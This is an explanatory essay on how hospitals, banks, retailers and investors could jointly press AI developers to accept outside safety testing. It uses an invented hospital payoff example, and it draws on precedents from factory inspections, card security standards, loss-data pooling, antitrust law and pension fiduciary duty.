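Even the Pentagon could not change Anthropic's terms by itself, so a hospital group that wants a developer to be more careful will probably need other hospitals to join it. But each hospital would rather let the others refuse to buy from the developer than do so itself.

In this invented example, ten hospital groups each choose between a developer's strongest model, which no outsider has tested, and a weaker one that outsiders have tested. A group that refuses the stronger model loses $2 million a year in productivity. Its refusal makes careless development slightly less profitable, which lowers the risk of an accident that would affect every hospital. This lower risk is worth $500,000 a year to each of the ten groups, or $5 million in total.

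Each refusal therefore does more good than it costs, but the group that refuses gets back only $500,000 of its $2 million. It is $1.5 million better off buying the untested model, whatever the others do. If all ten groups think this way, they have what economists call a collective action problem, where nobody refuses even though each group would gain $3 million a year if they all did.

Ten buyers acting separately will probably also ask for ten different tests. Suppose each test costs the developer $30 million, mostly through delay, and each hospital contract earns it $5 million. The developer would then lose money by running a test to keep a single contract. But if the groups all ask for the same test, running it once keeps all their contracts, and this is worth doing if at least seven groups insist. The hospitals then get the stronger model, properly tested, and those that insisted spend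 $100,000 each on lawyers and checks. The table assumes that the test makes each group as safe as if all ten had refused.

| Other groups that insist on testing | Ten different tests: insist | Ten different tests: buy anyway | One common test: insist | One common test: buy anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1.5 million | $0 | −$1.5 million | $0 |
| 5 | $1.0 million | $2.5 million | $1.0 million | $2.5 million |
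| 6 | $1.5 million | $3.0 million | $4.9 million | $3.0 million |
| 9 | $3.0 million | $4.5 million | $4.9 million | $5.0 million |

With a common test, a group that expects exactly six others to insist should join them. If nine others already insist, a group can save $100,000 by leaving the work to them, but a small penalty would prevent that. Getting started is difficult because a group that insists with fewer than six others still loses money, so each needs a good reason to believe that the rest will insist too.

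### Factory inspections in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands already paid for separate audits of their suppliers, but none had much reason to pay for repairs that would also benefit its competitors.

Within weeks, brands and two international union federations signed the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding five-year contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the contract covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. Independent engineers inspected each factory, published what they found and set deadlines for repairs. Brands had to help factories afford the repairs and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. They also promised to keep ordering from Bangladesh for the first two years, so they could not meet the standard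 by leaving the country.

The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and did so twice. In January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers. By then factories had fixed roughly 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though often long after the deadline. The number of lives this saved is harder to estimate, because the government also increased its inspections and a group of mostly American companies ran a separate programme.

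AI buyers could copy the contract more easily than the inspections. Engineers broadly agree on how much weight a column can bear, but evaluators do not yet agree on how to show that a model is safe to release.

### How card networks made shops protect their data

When thieves steal card numbers that a shop stored carelessly, banks and cardholders bear much of the cost. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate security rules into one standard, PCI DSS, and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain it. The standard has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card data when it crosses public networks. The largest shops need a yearly assessment, while small ones can usually fill in a questionnaire instead.

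The card networks enforce the standard through the banks that process shops' payments. A bank can pass the networks' fines on to a shop or stop processing its card payments, which few shops could survive. No shop has to persuade its competitors to join, because they all need the same few networks.

The results are mixed. The American retailer Target received its certificate in September 2013, and within months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Assessments by the telecoms company Verizon found that only 27.9% of organisations fully met the standard between their yearly checks in 2019, compared with 55.4% in 2016. A strong sanction evidently gets companies to seek a certificate, but they may stop following the standard once they have one. AI developers could do the same between evaluations.

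### How banks share their failures

Since 2002, banks have pooled anonymous records of their operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures, through ORX, an association they own. Observer reports that members use common definitions and that the banking database now contains more than a million events. A bank that has never suffered a certain kind of fraud can use the database to estimate how much that fraud would cost.

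ORX works because members receive other banks' data in return for their own, even though it has no power to punish a careless bank. International capital rules from 2004 also gave the largest banks a reason to want the data, because those that used their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses had to include data from outside the bank.

A similar pool for AI would help insurers set prices and help hospitals learn which faults to look for. It would do less to reward careful developers if the records hid the developers' names. Naming the model but not the hospital would solve that, although a developer might then press its customers not to report faults.

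| | Bangladesh Accord | Card security standard | ORX | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear test | Building and fire codes | Twelve main requirements | Common definitions of a loss | Partly: AIUC-1 covers agents, but nothing comparable covers training |
| Sanction | Loss of orders, and arbitration against brands | Fines, or loss of card payments | Loss of access to other banks' data | None that buyers share |
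| Few large participants | About 200 brands | Five card networks | Large banks | Few developers and cloud companies, but thousands of buyers |

The White House accord of September 2026 does not supply the missing sanction or require companies to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Bank regulators may do more. The same article reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. If regulators also asked banks for evidence about the models they buy, banks would have a reason to demand it together, as they did with loss data.

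Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to the card networks. Microsoft, for example, sells access to models from several developers and could require the same test of each, so no customer would have to go first. But it would risk losing sales of popular models, including those from companies it has invested in.

### What has PACT AI agreed so far?

The Partnership for Assurance, Credibility, and Trust on AI, or PACT AI, is the most relevant new coalition of buyers. It began in the summer of 2026, after a formation process that Lawfare describes as 90 days long. Its members include Mount Sinai Health System, Denver Health and the National Retail Federation, according to Observer.

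The National Retail Federation's *NRF Joins PACT AI as Founding Member to Build Trust* (2026) lists three aims for PACT AI: to develop and promote policy, to make AI assurance (independent checks that systems work as intended) a proper profession, and to expand the market for it. None of these aims commits members to refuse untested models. The federation represents retailers but does not buy AI for them, so its membership does not bind any of them.

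Several other members sell the services that the coalition promotes. Modulos (2026), a founding member, makes software for managing AI risk. SolasAI, another founding member, makes software that tests algorithms for fairness (MyChesCo, *SolasAI Joins Coalition to Set AI Assurance Standards*). The compliance firm 360 Advanced (2026) joined on 18 November. These firms' expertise is useful, but they will earn money if more companies buy checks, whether or not the checks make models safer. Hospitals and retailers would need enough votes to reject a test that was profitable to sell and easy to pass.

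None of these announcements mentions a requirement that members have adopted. That isn't surprising for a coalition a few months old, and the Bangladesh brands moved faster only after a disaster. Observer's opinion article urges major banks, health systems and retailers to agree on a first set of requirements and write them into their next contracts. One possible requirement comes from an open letter that about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed in October. They ask every organisation that develops, uses or tests AI systems capable of cyberattacks to adopt "high-assurance containment systems". Buyers would still have to define "high assurance".

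Sellers are organising similar groups. Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative in November with more than 40 organisations, including Mastercard, Volvo Cars and KPMG. They plan to develop open standards for AI systems that outsiders can verify, and Microsoft will build the results into its own products. The company says existing security tools cannot show what happens inside a model or check a model's account of its own behaviour. The standards could give buyers better evidence after an accident, but Microsoft did not say in the announcement that it would stop selling models that fail to meet them.

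A smaller group, the AI Trust and Security Consortium, calls itself independent and peer-governed in *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026), but that announcement came from Trust3 AI, which sells AI governance software. If every such group writes its own test, developers will again face many small demands, none of them worth meeting.

### What have investor coalitions achieved?

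The largest investor campaign on AI began in September 2022, when the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social issues, brought together investors managing more than $6 trillion. They asked technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI and show how they apply them. Some companies then published principles for the first time, but in 2023 most of the 200 companies the alliance tracked still had none. The campaign did not ask developers to delay models or submit them to outside tests.

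The $6 trillion figure overstates the investors' power because it includes all the assets they manage, including government bonds and shares in supermarkets. If they held 2% of it in Alphabet shares, their stake would be worth $120 billion, and Alphabet's founders could still outvote them.

Investors could also agree on what to ask. Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI* says that companies disclose little consistent information about AI risks, and the nonprofit has written recommendations on what companies should tell investors. According to Partnership on AI, its committee on business use of AI includes people from JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard, but also from Google, which sells AI models. A common questionnaire would at least let a pension fund compare developers' answers. Investors would then have to decide, together or separately, how to respond to bad answers.

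### When is a joint refusal illegal?

A hospital can legally refuse to buy from a developer for almost any reason, but if several hospitals agree to refuse together, they may violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some boycotts as illegal without considering whether they did any good, particularly when competitors with market power cut a rival off from something it needs. In other cases, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

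Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In the 1970s an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, saying that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that courts could not make an exception for safety.

Political boycotts have more legal protection than commercial ones. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that the US Constitution protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal rights. But in 1990 it refused to protect lawyers who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until Washington, D.C., raised their fees. Hospitals that jointly seek better contract terms for themselves would look more like the lawyers.

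Agreeing on a standard is usually safer than agreeing on a boycott, because each buyer can still decide whether to use the standard. The legal risk starts when the group refuses to deal with companies that fail it. In a 1961 case, an American gas association had tested burners and given a seal of approval to those that passed. A manufacturer that failed to get the seal complained that gas companies in the association would not supply gas for its burners. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed because of that alleged refusal.

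| Safer for a group of hospitals | Riskier |
|---|---|
| Publish a test that any developer can take | Publish a list of developers that members must avoid |
| Let each hospital decide whether to require the test | Promise one another to reject every untested model |
| Let independent experts write and apply the test | Let one developer fill the committee with its allies |
| Compare test results | Compare prices or negotiating plans |

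The committee matters because companies have abused standards before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an American safety code. The Supreme Court later held that they could be liable.

Competitors can be sued for imposing a rule together, even a sensible one. On the same day in October 2015, the American card networks all made shops without chip readers liable for certain fraud. Shops sued, alleging that the networks had coordinated the change, and the networks eventually settled for more than $200 million in total.

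In the invented example, a hospital that expects only three others to insist on testing would be helped most by a binding promise from three more, but the law discourages that promise because it could look like a boycott. The hospital can still announce its own policy and hope that others copy it. Regulators could also require the test, or a cloud company could impose it alone, without any agreement among buyers.

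### The states' case against three asset managers

Investors face a further difficulty because the largest own shares in competing companies. In November 2024 Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that the three had used their stakes in eight listed coal companies to reduce output, which raised energy prices (Farah, 2026, *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard*). The states cited the firms' membership of climate coalitions as evidence of collusion (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026, *Vanguard Settles on ESG*). The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement of interest in the case (Kelley Drye, *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit*).

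Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed most of the claims to proceed. The ruling meant only that the claims could be valid if the states proved their facts. Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. State Street still called the suit baseless, according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026).

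The promises Vanguard made may matter more than the money. Under the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), for five years its American funds will not do any of the following at US companies:

- submit shareholder proposals or nominate directors
- sell shares, or threaten to, in order to change what a company does
- try to direct a company's strategy or operations

Vanguard must also leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a large UN-supported investor network. At the start of each meeting with a company, it must say that its support for directors does not depend on the discussion.

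These terms rule out much of what an investor could do about AI. Vanguard could not threaten to sell its Alphabet shares to make Google allow outside testing. It probably could not press Google to delay a model either, because that would mean trying to direct the company's operations. But it may still discuss how boards oversee risk and whether companies disclose the risks the law requires them to. It could ask Alphabet's directors how they learn about security incidents and vote against them if the answer was poor, but it could not warn them beforehand that it would.

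On 2 November 2026 the judge narrowed the case against the other two but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of their electricity consumers, according to Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*. Two weeks later, Koenig (2026), in *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case*, reported that Democrats had won the attorney general's office in Texas and Iowa, among other states, and might drop the lawsuit. Koenig did not list Nebraska among those states, so its claim could outlast the others.

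No court has decided whether the asset managers broke the law, but investors interested in AI safety can already see which requests are risky. If funds that own shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic jointly asked all three to release models more slowly, a court could treat the request as a plan to reduce output, which is what the states alleged about coal. A single fund could much more easily defend asking each company to publish its results from outside tests.

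### May a pension fund consider the harm?

Pension fund trustees have a fiduciary duty to manage the money only for the fund's members. American law requires trustees of most private employers' pension funds to act solely in members' interest in order to provide benefits, and in 2014 the Supreme Court interpreted "benefits" to mean financial benefits. On this view, a trustee may avoid investing in a careless developer if an accident would hurt the fund's returns, but may not accept lower returns to protect people outside the fund.

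There are good arguments for such a narrow duty. Members disagree about politics but nearly all want a pension, and trustees with several goals can excuse poor returns by pointing to another goal. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting BlackRock's environmental and social aims influence their retirement plan. He later awarded no damages because the employees had not proved a loss, but the ruling may still make other employers cautious.

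Supporters of "universal ownership" accept that trustees should pursue returns, and argue that doing so can give them a reason to care about harm. A universal owner is a fund so large and diversified that it holds shares across the whole economy. Suppose such a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and a developer can save $2 billion by skipping tests that would prevent expected losses totaling $5 billion at other listed companies. If the developer skips the tests, the fund gains $20 million from its shares in the developer but can expect to lose $50 million on its other shares, so even a trustee who cared only about money would want the tests done.

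The argument depends heavily on the numbers. If testing also delayed a model that would have earned other companies $4 billion, the fund would lose $10 million by insisting on testing. Universal owners gain from fast AI progress but also lose from accidents, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The calculation also excludes harm to people who own no shares, unless that harm reduces companies' profits.

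Larger funds also have more reason to pay for a campaign. If a campaign for testing costs $1 million, the fund that owns 1% of everything can expect to gain $30 million when the campaign succeeds, leaving aside the delay. A fund that owns 0.01% would gain only $300,000, so it would rather let the larger fund pay.

The law has not fully accepted this reasoning. In Vanguard's settlement, the clause on what Vanguard may discuss with companies refers to shareholder value "at the particular company in question". The settlement also defines its investors' financial interests as the best long-term returns for each fund, which could be read as letting a fund that holds the whole market count losses at other companies. A developer's directors have no duty to protect a pension fund's other investments. A universal owner that asks competing developers to slow down for the sake of its whole portfolio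 also provides the kind of evidence the states were looking for in the coal case.

### State laws against ESG investing

Some American states have passed laws that discourage investors from using environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria. A 2023 Florida law requires managers of state money to consider only financial factors. The law should still allow a fund to avoid a developer whose poor security threatens the fund's returns, but a manager would be wise to record that reason and not cite any broader benefit to society.

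Texas went further in 2021 by telling state funds to avoid financial companies that boycotted oil and gas. It blacklisted BlackRock in 2022, and a state school fund withdrew about $8.5 billion from the company in 2024. BlackRock left a major climate coalition in January 2025, and Texas removed it from the blacklist that June. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the company has regained the favour of the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them.

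The Texas law is an example of purchasing power. The state had a fairly clear test, a sanction and a large amount of money under one authority, so it did not have to persuade other buyers to go first. The lawsuit and pressure from other states probably also influenced BlackRock, since $8.5 billion was less than 0.1% of the money it managed. The law concerned energy companies, so a fund could have refused to invest in a careless AI developer without breaking it, but refusing to finance the gas plant that supplied the developer's data centre might have broken it.
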